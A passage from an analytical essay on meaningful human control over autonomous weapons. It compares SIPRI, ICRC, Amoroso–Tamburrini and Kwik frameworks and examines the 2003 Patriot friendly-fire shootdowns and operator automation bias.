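An example with invented numbers shows what limits on time and area can achieve. A commander sends a loitering munition to search farmland for armoured vehicles. Tractors also match its target profile. There are none in the area at launch, but they enter at random at an average rate of 0.05 an hour, or one every twenty hours. If each arrival is independent of the others, the chance that at least one tractor enters during the search is

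chance = 1 − e^(−rt)

where r is the number of arrivals per hour, t is the length of the search in hours and e is about 2.718.

| Search | Average number of arrivals | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole area, two hours** | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| **Whole area, twenty minutes** | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| **A quarter of the area, two hours** | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| **A quarter of the area, twenty minutes** | 0.004 | 0.4% |

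These are the chances that a tractor enters, not that the munition hits one. The munition might find an armoured vehicle first, or never pass over the tractor. But the figures leave out any tractor the commander overlooked at launch and any farm workers standing near a real armoured vehicle.

The results for the smaller area also assume that a quarter of the land receives a quarter of the tractors. If tractors arrive by driving across the boundary, the number of arrivals may depend on the perimeter instead. A square with a quarter of the area has half the perimeter, and half as many arrivals over two hours would give a chance of about 4.9%. Tractors also don't arrive at random, since there are more at harvest time and families may use them to flee a battle.

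Boulanin and colleagues explain why a shorter and smaller search is safer, but they never say what chance counts as "reasonable certainty". One commander could accept a 9.5% chance of a tractor entering the search area and another refuse a 1.7% chance, and both could claim to meet the requirement. Over a hundred missions, a tractor would enter about nine or ten times at 9.5%, and about once or twice at 1.7%. The acceptable chance presumably also depends on what might enter, since endangering a school bus full of children is worse than endangering one tractor driver, but the study does not say how to account for this.

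### What the 2021 study of the law added

In the SIPRI study *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) examined how much control the law already requires. They concluded that lawful use requires people to be able to foresee the weapon's effects reliably, administer its operation so that those effects stay within legal limits, and trace what happened back to the people responsible.

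The emphasis on tracing was new. If a munition destroys a tractor and itself, and leaves no record of what its sensors detected or who set its target profile, an investigator cannot tell whether the commander was reckless or the software failed. By this reasoning, the lawful use of a weapon partly depends on keeping such records.

The study also examined when an attack begins and ends. An existing treaty rule on mines applies from the moment somebody places them, and Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac think activation is probably the nearest equivalent for an autonomous weapon. A possible exception is a munition that its crew activates far from the target area and that starts searching only when it arrives. The attack might end when the weapon switches off, runs out of ammunition or stops searching. If the user changes the target profile in flight, it may be unclear whether the old attack continues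 or a new one has begun, and a new attack presumably requires a new legal assessment.

Another question is how much can count as a single target. The law forbids an attacker to bombard several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. This rule might prevent a commander from sending a munition to strike every military vehicle in a town in a single mission, but it might not if the vehicles belong to a larger, identifiable objective. The researchers urged states to explain how broadly they define a "single" objective.

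Their main finding was that IHL gives no general answer about the type and degree of human involvement required. Some states and experts, like one of the camps at the 2019 workshop, think the law obliges people to make the judgements themselves, while others think it regulates only effects. If it regulates only effects, the 2020 demand for judgement and intent may be good ethics but is not a legal requirement. The 2021 study also listed the level of predictability that IHL requires as an open question, so it did not quantify reasonable certainty either.

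### From measures to proposed rules

The ICRC had been asking states for limits since 2015, but had not said whether these should be law, policy or shared practice. In May 2021, in *ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems* (ICRC, 2021), it recommended two bans and four kinds of limit, all to be set in law, and cited the 2020 study as part of their basis.

| Control measure in 2020 | Rule the ICRC proposed in 2021 |
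|---|---|
| **Predictable design** | A ban on weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain |
| **Extra control when people are the target** | A ban on weapons that people design or use to apply force against persons |
| **Narrow target types** | Limits on targets, such as allowing only objects that are military by nature |
| **Limits on area and duration** | Limits on duration, area and scale, so that people can judge each specific attack |
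| **Keeping civilians away** | Limits on situations of use, such as allowing only places without civilians |
| **Supervision and intervention** | Requirements for effective supervision and timely intervention and deactivation |

The biggest change concerns weapons that target people. The 2020 study asked for close human control over them, whereas the ICRC wanted to prohibit autonomous ones. It argued that people surrender, react to wounds and take part in fighting in too many ways for any target profile to capture. It also objected on ethical grounds to what it called "death by algorithm". As far as it knew, anti-personnel mines were the only such weapons in use at the time. The ban would not cover munitions that target tanks, even though they may kill the crew. The ICRC's ethical concerns extend to these munitions but are, in its view, most acute when a weapon targets people directly.

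A supporter of Crootof's floor might object that these rules could lead to more deaths if autonomous weapons proved more accurate than soldiers. The ICRC replied that we should compare people who attack targets they have chosen with people who use a weapon without choosing its specific targets, rather than compare machines with people. It claimed that autonomous weapons reduce precision because their users know less about what the weapons will hit. The ICRC is right about what users know, but that does not settle which weapon kills more civilians. A munition might recognise a tank more reliably than a tired gunner does, and only evidence about particular weapons in particular places could show whether this outweighs the user's ignorance.

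The proposals attracted attention immediately. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich, called them "potentially game-changing" in Defense One (2021). Another expert predicted in the same article that the argument would move to the meaning of terms such as "unpredictable autonomous weapon". The prediction was reasonable, because a ban on effects that people cannot "sufficiently" predict still requires someone to decide what is sufficient.

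In 2026 the ICRC described a stricter duty for the user, saying that before activation commanders must ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. The ICRC also treats each time the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack that begins at activation. A commander therefore could not treat a day of strikes as one attack, although a single decision to launch might still cover them all.

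This duty extends only to changes that are "reasonably foreseeable". In the farmland example, a tractor with a 9.5% chance of appearing is surely foreseeable, so the commander would have to shorten the search, reduce its area or prevent the munition from striking tractors. It is much less clear whether a 0.4% chance is enough.

The ICRC presented its 2021 proposals as consistent with current military practice, which made them look realistic. By 2026, however, it was pointing to military interest and investment in swarms and in "offensive" systems such as loitering munitions. In its yearbook summary, SIPRI (2026) listed autonomous weapons and drone swarms among the technologies that armed forces now use routinely, and noted the questions this raises about human oversight. If practice moves further from the proposed limits, they will be harder to defend as a description of what careful militaries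 already do.

SIPRI's researchers have also written about why states find it hard to agree. In February 2025, Boulanin, Bruun, Goussac and Alexander Blanchard published a SIPRI backgrounder on dilemmas in the policy debate. In September, Blanchard and Goussac published SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It concluded that more than a decade of talks had brought limited progress, and set out possible next steps for states, which were due to decide in 2026 how to continue.

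### Does a flexible mix leave any minimum?

If every control measure can compensate for another, an armed force can defend almost any combination of them. A navy could cite its exclusion zone to justify having no radio link, and an army could justify having no exclusion zone because its weapon has a narrow target profile. Critics can reasonably object that this leaves courts and weapons inspectors without a fixed standard to enforce.

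Boulanin and colleagues avoided a single formula because their scenarios suggested that no one combination of measures suits every situation, and because they thought writing detailed technical criteria into a rule might be counterproductive. They also wanted rules about people's obligations to outlast any particular technology.

Two more invented cases support them. If five matching civilian vehicles an hour enter an area beside a busy road, the chance of at least one arriving in twenty minutes is about 81%. If one matching civilian ship enters a remote patch of sea every 10,000 hours, the chance of at least one arriving in two days is about 0.5%. A universal twenty-minute limit would permit the search beside the road but forbid the two-day search at sea, which is far safer.

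This is a good argument against a fixed number of minutes or square kilometres, but a weaker one against other fixed rules. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people applies regardless of place or duration, and an inspector could often check a weapon's design against it. The 2020 study itself comes close to setting a general minimum for the kinds of control, though not for the amount. It says that most situations call for all three kinds, that planning cannot replace control at the point of use, and that people should supervise weapons in all but the most static and predictable environments.

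A fixed limit on risk would adapt to different places better than a fixed limit on time, but commanders rarely have a reliable figure for how often civilian vehicles enter an area, and an ambitious commander could choose a convenient estimate. IHL generally relies on words such as "feasible" and "excessive" for similar reasons, but this leaves each armed force to decide what those words mean in an attack, at least until somebody investigates. The 2021 condition of tracing could help. If commanders had to record what they expected to enter the search area and why they accepted the risk, investigators could compare one commander's idea of reasonable certainty with another's.

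## Amoroso, Tamburrini and Kwik: requirements that vary with the weapon and the mission

Amoroso and Tamburrini would give armed forces much less freedom to choose their own mix of control measures than Boulanin and colleagues would. They want a person to choose every target unless states have agreed on an exception for a particular kind of weapon and use. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, by the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik (2022), instead sets out step by step what a commander must know and do when using any autonomous weapon. Kwik's test suits more weapons, but it leaves the commander to judge how much control is enough.

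### Three roles for a person

Amoroso and Tamburrini derive the purpose of human control from three common arguments against autonomous weapons. Because such weapons may break IHL, a person must act as a fail-safe, stopping a malfunction before it leads to an attack on civilians or to excessive harm. They point out that machine-learning software can make bizarre errors that a human operator would easily notice.

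A person must also be in a position where a court could hold them to account, because a weapon's mistakes may leave nobody criminally responsible. A person must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers, because machine killing offends human dignity. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) lists the names Amoroso and Tamburrini gave these roles: fail-safe actor, accountability attractor and moral agency enactor.

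For Amoroso and Tamburrini, control has to serve all three purposes at once, so accuracy alone is never enough. They would reject a weapon that never hit a civilian if a program decided which soldiers to kill, whereas Crootof's minimum standard gives no reason to reject it. They also don't think the compensation a state would pay under Crootof's war torts can make up for a lack of criminal responsibility, because compensation repairs harm but doesn't declare, as a conviction does, that somebody did wrong.

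### Five levels and a strict default

Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale by Noel Sharkey of ICRAC to describe how much control a person has. Levels L1 to L4 correspond to the four types of deliberation in the study by Boulanin and colleagues, which leaves out L5.

- **L1:** A person selects the target.
- **L2:** A person chooses from a program's list.
- **L3:** A person approves the program's choice.
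- **L4:** A person supervises and can stop the attack.
- **L5:** No person is involved after activation.

The default, L1 or L2, applies to every weapon and every use that states have not expressly exempted, so a government could not argue that the rules don't cover a new kind of weapon.

The default and the next level down overlap when the program's list contains only one target, because choosing from the list (L2) is then the same as approving the program's choice (L3). Engineers could move a weapon from one level to the other by changing what the screen displays.

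Amoroso and Tamburrini partly guard against this by setting requirements for the quality of a person's involvement as well as its level. Training must teach operators where the weapon is likely to fail and how to resist automation bias. The weapon's design must let them understand the information it is using and find out why it proposes a particular target. A person who approves every strike but cannot learn the reasons would lack meaningful control. In 2019 they thought that deep neural networks, the technology behind most modern AI, mostly could not meet these conditions, and they ruled out weapons that did not. The ICRC was still warning in 2026 that AI makes weapons much less predictable.

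### If-then rules and the exceptions they allow

States would write each exception as an "if-then" rule. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part states the level of control required. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest the following pattern.

| Weapon and use | Least control allowed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Anything without an agreed exception** | L2 | People should choose the targets |
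| **Planned attacks on targets that people have already identified and mapped** | L3 | The operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed |
| **Attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas** | L3 | Somebody must check whether the targets have surrendered or are wounded |
| **Purely defensive weapons, such as those that shoot down rockets** | L4 | People react too slowly to approve each shot |
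| **Weapons that loiter, learn or swarm** | Pressure towards L1 or L2 | Their behaviour is harder to predict |

Amoroso and Tamburrini allow no exception for L5. They accept that limiting where and for how long a weapon operates reduces its autonomy, but they do not think such limits usually amount to meaningful control.

For the third row, they give the example of the SGR-A1, a South Korean robot sentry in the demilitarised zone on the border with North Korea. It reportedly had a fully autonomous mode, though as of 2019 nobody seemed to have switched that mode on. Under their rules, a soldier would have to approve each shot.

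Sharkey had rejected arrangements in which an attack goes ahead unless somebody vetoes it in time. Amoroso and Tamburrini, his colleagues at ICRAC, accept such arrangements for missile defence, and so avoid ICRAC's difficulty in reconciling its own conditions with Phalanx. In 2019 their exception covered any weapon with "exclusively defensive functions", which might have included a gun that protects a base by firing at approaching soldiers. By 2021 they had narrowed it to defence against objects. This fits better with the three roles they give human control, because shooting down a rocket does not involve deciding whether a person should live.

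### The rule applied to a gun that shoots down rockets

One sample rule from their later work is roughly that if a weapon only defends against objects and its surroundings are sufficiently structured (orderly enough that surprises are unlikely), a person must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it.

MANTIS is a German system that protects occupied sites from shells and rockets. In a hypothetical case, it guards a remote camp under closed airspace, and its software follows fixed rules.

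| Input | MANTIS at the camp | Effect on the level |
|---|---|---|
| **What: purpose** | Defends an occupied site | Supports the exception |
| **What: type of target** | Shells and rockets, with nobody inside | Supports the exception |
| **What: planned or not** | Targets appear without warning | Rules out the exception for planned attacks |
| **Where** | Closed airspace, no civilians nearby | Supports the exception |
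| **How** | Stays in place, does not learn or swarm | Gives no reason to demand more control |
| **Result** | **L4** | An operator supervises and can stop the gun |

If the same gun stood beside a busy civilian airport, its surroundings would probably no longer count as structured. The default would then apply, and an operator would have to choose each rocket as a target before the gun could fire. There would be no time for that, so in practice the gun would be unusable.

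Suppose engineers give the gun a program that has learned from recordings of past attacks and distinguishes rockets from birds more accurately. Learned decision-making counts in favour of requiring L1 or L2, so a lawful gun could become unlawful even though it is more accurate. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not say how much weight this factor carries, or whether good test results could offset it. They concede that people may be unable to follow how defences that respond in a split second reach their decisions. For these defences they suggest special design rules, such as a display that colours each incoming object according to how closely it resembles a known projectile.

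### How small a search area turns L5 into L1

Amoroso and Tamburrini allow one exception to the ban on L5. An attack can count as human-controlled if the limits on its area and time are so tight that every targeting decision is reliably traceable to a person.

They give the example of a salvo of guided munitions that coordinate so that no two hit the same target. If the order is to destroy "that specific line of enemy tanks", they classify the attack as L1 because they regard the person who gave the order as having chosen all the targets, even though each munition seems to select its own tank. Scharre and Horowitz reached a similar result with their idea of a "specific group" of targets.

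Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception for Brimstone, the British anti-tank missile, when it searches an area that its user has marked out, though they call it a borderline case. The user must have good reason to believe that there are targets in the area, since the missile cannot loiter and would otherwise be wasted. But they see a missing link between the user's decision and the vehicle that the missile hits. They add that in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a modification that let a person select the target with a laser, which they take as evidence that even the missile's main user had doubts about autonomous attack.

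They do not say how small the box would have to be, so their proposal, like the earlier lists, leaves it unclear where to draw the line. This is less of a problem here, because in doubtful cases the default applies and a person has to choose the target.

### What the treaty would contain

The rules would form part of a treaty with separate sections on training, design and use. A government that wanted less control over a weapon than the default requires might have to tell the other parties which exception it was relying on. Amoroso and Tamburrini also take up an earlier proposal that states keep records of every engagement and hand them to a treaty organisation if there is good evidence of illegal autonomous attacks. An inspector could use these records to check whether an operator chose a target, which is easier than checking whether a commander had "sufficient" information.

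They oppose leaving the exceptions to each country's own weapons reviews. Two countries might apply different criteria to the same weapon, and a government might relax its criteria when it wanted to use a weapon that had failed its review.

### Kwik's five elements

Kwik thought the many lists of conditions had more in common than their wording suggested. He collected conditions for meaningful human control from statements, reports and articles that states, organisations and scholars published between 2013 and 2021, and gave every source equal weight. He started from a 2020 study by Amanda Musco Eklund, who had sorted definitions of meaningful human control into six elements, and he also explained how the elements depend on one another.

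This method can show what people who write about control tend to agree on, but not whether the elements prevent unlawful strikes, since a popular condition may still be useless in battle.

The central figure is the "Deployer", the person who makes the final decision to use the weapon. This is usually the officer with authority to assign weapons to targets. The table applies each element to an officer who wants to use a loitering munition against enemy radars in a valley.

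| Element | What the commander must know or do | In the valley |
|---|---|---|
| **Awareness** | Understand the weapon, the surroundings and how they will affect each other, including enemy countermeasures | Find out which civilian transmitters resemble a radar, get recent images and ask what jamming would do |
| **Weaponeering** | Decide whether to use this weapon at all | Choose another weapon if the images are too old |
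| **Context control** | Limit the weapon's targets, munitions, area and time, and perhaps keep a live link to it | Exclude the village and allow one strike within twenty minutes |
| **Predictability** | Foresee the likely results | Estimate what else the munition might hit |
| **Accountability** | Answer for these decisions if the attack breaks the law | Explain the launch to an investigator |

Most of this is familiar from Article 36's elements, but Kwik treats predictability and accountability as results rather than separate tasks. A commander can make a weapon's effects easier to predict by learning more about the weapon or restricting it further. Kwik also adds a final step that his sources rarely mention, in which the commander studies the strike's effects and uses the findings to plan the next one.

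Awareness includes knowing what the software has learned. Kwik repeats a well-known story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network that seemed to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones but was responding to whether the sky was cloudy or sunny. A commander who knew only the network's test score would have trusted it even in weather that made it misidentify tanks.

### Control before launch

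Kwik considers the decision whether to use a weapon at all to be the strongest form of control over it. A commander who does not understand a munition can choose not to use it. Kwik therefore starts the commander's duties with gathering intelligence, before the choice of weapon, as Ekelhof and Roorda do. He mentions design and training only as preparation and does not include a weapon's whole life in the framework.

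Kwik does not settle whether a commander also needs a live link to supervise the weapon and intervene. His sources rarely objected to one another's conditions on the other elements, but they disagreed outright about the live link, so he included it with a warning that it might not be a valid requirement. An L5 weapon could meet every element except this one, although Amoroso and Tamburrini say that L5 is incompatible with meaningful control. A peer reviewer of *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* praised the article but noted that Kwik was "very reluctant to express an opinion" on the few real controversies.

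Kwik is also unclear about whether strict limits can make up for poor understanding. Following Roorda, he says that a commander who knows too little about a weapon can compensate by restricting it much more. But he also cites a 2021 article he co-wrote, which argued that software can be too opaque to use lawfully. These positions are compatible only if limits stop helping beyond some degree of opacity, and he does not say what that degree is. The same reviewer suspected that he underestimated how far AI is a "black box".

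### Does careful preparation close the accountability gap?

Kwik presents his elements as an answer to the accountability gap. To blame a person for an unlawful strike, a court usually needs to find both a guilty state of mind and an act that caused the result. Awareness and predictability establish knowledge, because a commander who has studied the weapon and the area cannot plausibly claim ignorance. The commander's decisions to use the weapon and how to limit it count as the act, even if the munition selected its target hours later.

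This works well against a reckless commander, who could hardly blame the software. But Kwik also says that accountability "follows naturally" once a commander has carried out the earlier steps properly. The opposite seems more likely, because a careful commander whose munition hits a hospital through a rare fault has a good defence, as in Crootof's hard case.

### What an engineer could test

Philosophers and engineers have tried to build control into the system itself. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions for this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). As Calvert summarises them, "tracking" means that the system acts in line with human reasons and intentions, and "tracing" means that one or more people can influence the system and bear moral responsibility for what it does.

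An engineer could test tracking in a simulator by changing one fact at a time. If a school bus parks beside the target, the weapon should hold fire, because its users would have a reason to. If only the colour of the target changes, it should behave as before. To test tracing, the engineer could look, for each thing the weapon might do, for a named person who could have prevented it and knew enough to answer for it. Unlike the five levels, neither test depends on whether a person approves the strike.

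*Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023), from the Dutch research institute TNO, proposed a procedure for developing and checking such systems. A team that includes lawyers, ethicists, soldiers, engineers and NGOs lists the unintended harms a system might cause in a particular setting, and agrees on the goals and values it should respect. If necessary, the team turns these into a "harm model", which may be a short set of rules or a mathematical formula. The paper suggests that simple rules may be enough for Goalkeeper, a gun that protects Dutch warships. Engineers then test, for instance by simulation, whether the system keeps unintended harm below an agreed level in many situations. The team repeats the process throughout the system's life.

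TNO's paper also allows for a person "before the loop", whose values engineers build into the software in advance because nobody could react in time during the attack. In the paper's example, small drones carrying grenades attack a UN compound while refugees are walking towards it. The commander uses live images from her own drone to avoid shooting at drones above the refugees. When the images disappear, she switches the defences to automatic because their designers have programmed them not to fire at drones above people. In this mode, the defences are less accurate than a skilled operator.

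Elands and colleagues say that a human operator must take over whenever the harm model does not cover the situation. But in the example, the commander switched to automatic because she could no longer see, so she would have to take over while still unable to see. They describe the method as promising but "still heavily under research", and note that no institution yet exists to judge whether a team represents everyone it should.

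Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, who include a TNO researcher, describe five patterns of control in a later paper, *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that the right pattern depends on the setting and on what the available people and machines can do.

Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, offers a framework for any autonomous system, from weapons to surgical robots. He arranges people by how close they are to the system's actions. A driver is close and influences how a car performs a manoeuvre, while designers, regulators and society are further away and influence why it behaves as it does. In earlier work on automated cars, he and his colleagues scored how much meaningful control each of these people could exercise. An engineer could do the same for a munition and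 might discover, for example, that the only person who understands its target profile left the project years ago. Scoring would reveal that gap but would not establish what score is sufficient.

### A strict default or a flexible test?

The TNO scenario is a good test of both approaches. The system seems to qualify for L4 because it is defensive and the drones have nobody on board, but the surroundings are hardly structured, with refugees moving around the compound. If the L4 exception does not apply, the commander has to choose each drone herself, which she cannot do without images, so she would have to stop firing and let the drones reach a compound that refugees are about to enter.

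Kwik's test would let a commander under attack switch the system to automatic, provided that she knew its error rate and had reduced it as far as she could. Switching may well be the better decision, but that depends on her being honest with herself about the error rate, which she has every reason to underestimate while under attack.

A strict default can also forbid attacks that pose almost no risk to civilians. In the two-day search of a remote patch of sea, for example, a civilian ship was very unlikely to appear. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still require a person to approve each strike, because enemy warships have crews, so the munition would need a working radio link for two days. They answer in part that somebody must be able to notice a crew surrendering, even when the risk to civilians is low.

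In return, the default sets a minimum that a commander cannot argue away, which the flexible approaches lack. Amoroso and Tamburrini contrasted it with the ICRC's 2021 proposals, which permit autonomous weapons within limits unless one of two bans applies. Under their model, states would have to agree before anyone used a weapon with less control than the default requires.

The model's main weakness is that it depends on that agreement. Countries that rely on missile defences will stay outside the treaty if states approve too few exceptions, but if they approve too many, the default will cover few weapons that anyone wants to build. Amoroso and Tamburrini hoped that exceptions would win over governments that feared losing Phalanx or Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets. They thought that if talks in the CCW remained stuck, states might negotiate elsewhere, as they did over landmines.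 But such a treaty would not bind countries that refused to join.

Kwik's framework needs no such agreement, but he admits that it is only a first step. Lawyers would still have to work out how transparent a weapon must be and how much intelligence a commander must gather. States could combine the two approaches by agreeing on a level of human control for each kind of weapon and then using Kwik's elements to check that the person exercising that control knows enough to do so.

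### Criticism from 2025 and 2026

Calvert objects that Kwik concentrates on one person, whom Calvert calls the operator, although many others influence a weapon. Kwik actually focuses on the commander who decides to deploy the weapon, and the operator only supervises it if there is a live link. Calvert's objection to concentrating on one person is still fair. If the engineers chose a misleading target profile, Kwik's commander may do everything right and still lack control. Kwik acknowledges that many of his elements depend on earlier decisions, but he leaves those decisions out.

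*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing the language of control with that of command. The paper defines meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. It argues that this sets the benefits of autonomy against people's reluctance to give up control, and that the idea of command could ease the tension. The definition fits L4 well but not Kwik's account, in which a commander may exercise most control before launch. Anyone who accepts his account has less need of a new word, and he had already written that his conclusions would hold even if states abandoned the term "meaningful human control".

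Others have tried to turn the elements into a number. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores human control over a cyber weapon as

control = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

where each letter stands for a score from 0 to 1. U is how well the state understands the weapon, P how well it can predict the weapon's actions, O whether it can override the weapon in real time, T whether it has time to intervene, and A whether it can audit decisions afterwards. The weights are only illustrative, and the authors found no published research that would justify a particular set. They cite a study in which panels from the military, foreign policy, NGOs and industry most consistently chose human oversight, predictability and accountability as important values, but that study did not measure how much each one should count.

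The deeper problem with adding the scores together is that, whatever the weights, high scores on some of the five components can make up for zeros on others. A weapon that nobody can stop scores 0 for O and T, but it still gets 0.60 overall if its owners understand, predict and audit it perfectly. A weapon that scores 0.6 on everything, including the power to override it, gets the same total. To turn the formula into a minimum standard, somebody would have to set a separate minimum score for each component, much as Amoroso and Tamburrini refuse to trade away the power to stop an attack.

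## What air defence and targeting software show about human control in practice

Several proposals for meaningful human control would allow a weapon to find and fire at targets while an operator watches and can stop the attack. This safeguard works only if the operator can tell when an attack is a mistake. Air defence crews have worked this way for decades, and their record is the best evidence of whether operators can do so. The evidence about software that recommends targets to commanders is newer, and there is much less of it.

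### Twenty-eight systems and six seconds

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least sixty states have operated. They include short-range guns such as Phalanx, longer-range missiles such as the American Patriot, and systems that intercept ballistic missiles. For each one, Bode and Watts described which tasks its designers had automated and how later upgrades changed the operator's job. Where they could find figures, they also recorded how quickly the system can fire in automatic mode after detecting a target, and how many targets it can handle at once.

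Several of the short-range systems, including the Dutch-made Goalkeeper, reportedly react in about six seconds. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten and can engage up to 36 targets at once. The operator formally has a veto, but six seconds is hardly enough to find out what the target is. Bode and Watts conclude that decades of upgrades have left operators with a role that is minimal but "impossibly complex", with little to do until the system fails and then far too much.

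The figures come from open sources such as manufacturers' publicity, defence ministries and the press, and manufacturers have good reason to advertise speed. The catalogue shows how little time automatic mode leaves for a veto, but not how often crews rely on that mode, since armed forces rarely publish their rules of engagement.

### What a Patriot crew saw

Bode and Watts also examined failures involving four systems. The clearest official account concerns a British Tornado jet that an American Patriot battery shot down during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The main source is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry.

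In the early hours of 23 March, local time, two Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait, and the second had just begun its descent. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly towards them. The battery sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. It fired and hit the second Tornado, killing both airmen aboard.

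The symbol showed only what the computer had concluded about the object. The software classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, rather than just those Iraq was likely to have, and were broad enough that a descending jet could meet them.

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes, but that covers the time from the computer's classification of the aircraft to its destruction.

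In that minute the crew could have tried three things. They could have sent a simpler type of query that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes for it. The Tornado might not have answered anyway, because its equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. They could have asked their battalion headquarters what was flying nearby, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no data link and could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. Or they could have waited. The inquiry thought that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting is hard for people who believe a missile is about to hit them. The crew had also been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

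| Proposed condition | What the crew had |
|---|---|
| **Full awareness of the area (ICRAC)** | A symbol on a screen and no data link to the wider air picture |
| **Time to deliberate (ICRAC)** | About one minute |
| **Accurate information on context and technology (Article 36)** | A false classification, and training that had not focused on false alarms |
| **A specific target profile (Boulanin and colleagues)** | Criteria broad enough to include a friendly jet |
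| **Training that ensures effective control (Horowitz and Scharre)** | Full training, but in generic threats and not those specific to Iraq |
| **A person who can prevent the attack (most proposals)** | Yes |

The battery clearly met only one condition, and meeting it did not help because nothing on the screen gave the crew a reason to hold fire. Amoroso and Tamburrini allow mere supervision of defensive weapons only in orderly surroundings. The sky was full of returning jets, so their default would have required a person to choose the target. But a person who saw the same symbol and had the same minute to decide would probably still have chosen the Tornado.

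US Central Command's investigation found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules of engagement and without negligence. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), nobody was charged or disciplined. The incident comes close to Crootof's hard case, in which someone makes a fatal mistake but nobody has committed a crime.

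### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Despite its accidents, Patriot did well in the same war at its main task, defending against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and that none caused any damage or deaths. It called the missile defence "a substantial success".

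But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same thirty days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even very accurate software will be wrong in a worrying share of its warnings. Suppose, as an illustration, that it mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. Two of Patriot's eleven actual engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

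The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to this war, and it recommended giving operators more control. It also cautioned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exactly what caused the accidents.

### A second look that fired the missile

Patriot also shot down a US Navy F-18 in 2003. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the incident in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until a person made a launcher ready.

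On 2 April, radar interference created a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to make their launchers ready but did not intend to fire. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, but its own sensor detected the F-18, and the strike killed the pilot.

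An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley disagreed, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

The standby rule required a deliberate human act before every launch, but it failed because the officer did not know, or forgot under pressure, what that act would do. An order like this one could satisfy a treaty that only required a person to authorise each launch.

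### Boredom, lost awareness and fading skills

After the accidents, the general in charge of air defence training asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect anyone to stay vigilant for long while watching a machine that nearly always works.

Operators can also lose situational awareness, which is the knowledge of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. They build up this knowledge while controlling a weapon directly, but if they only monitor it, they have to reconstruct the situation when an alarm sounds. They are also slower to notice that something is wrong and to take over, and in an air defence battle the time to decide may run out before they have done so.

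Automation also takes over the routine work that used to keep operators' skills up, leaving them the rare and difficult cases. Simulators help, but Hawley warns that it is hard to train people for extreme situations, where skill matters most. Yet after Patriot's apparent successes in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training. According to one account that Bode and Watts cite, a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire on the Tornado.

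Automation bias makes all this worse. In the Patriot units it resulted partly from policy, because the Army taught crews to trust the system without question. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. According to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal, his laboratory's team identified a loss of "effective control" as the main human shortfall. Effective control requires operators, not the system, to make the final decision on whether to shoot.

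The Army responded by adding oversight to decisions about firing and teaching operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that it had not lengthened training much and still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. A decade after the accidents, DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, also found Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements.

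Hawley does not oppose automation. He thinks operators who trust the system too little and keep intervening could themselves be a danger during a large missile salvo. Knowing when to trust the system is difficult, and people learn it only through long experience with hard cases. Boulanin and colleagues were right not to rely on supervision alone, but even as one control measure among several, supervision by a new crew is worth much less than supervision by an expert one.

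### Three airliners

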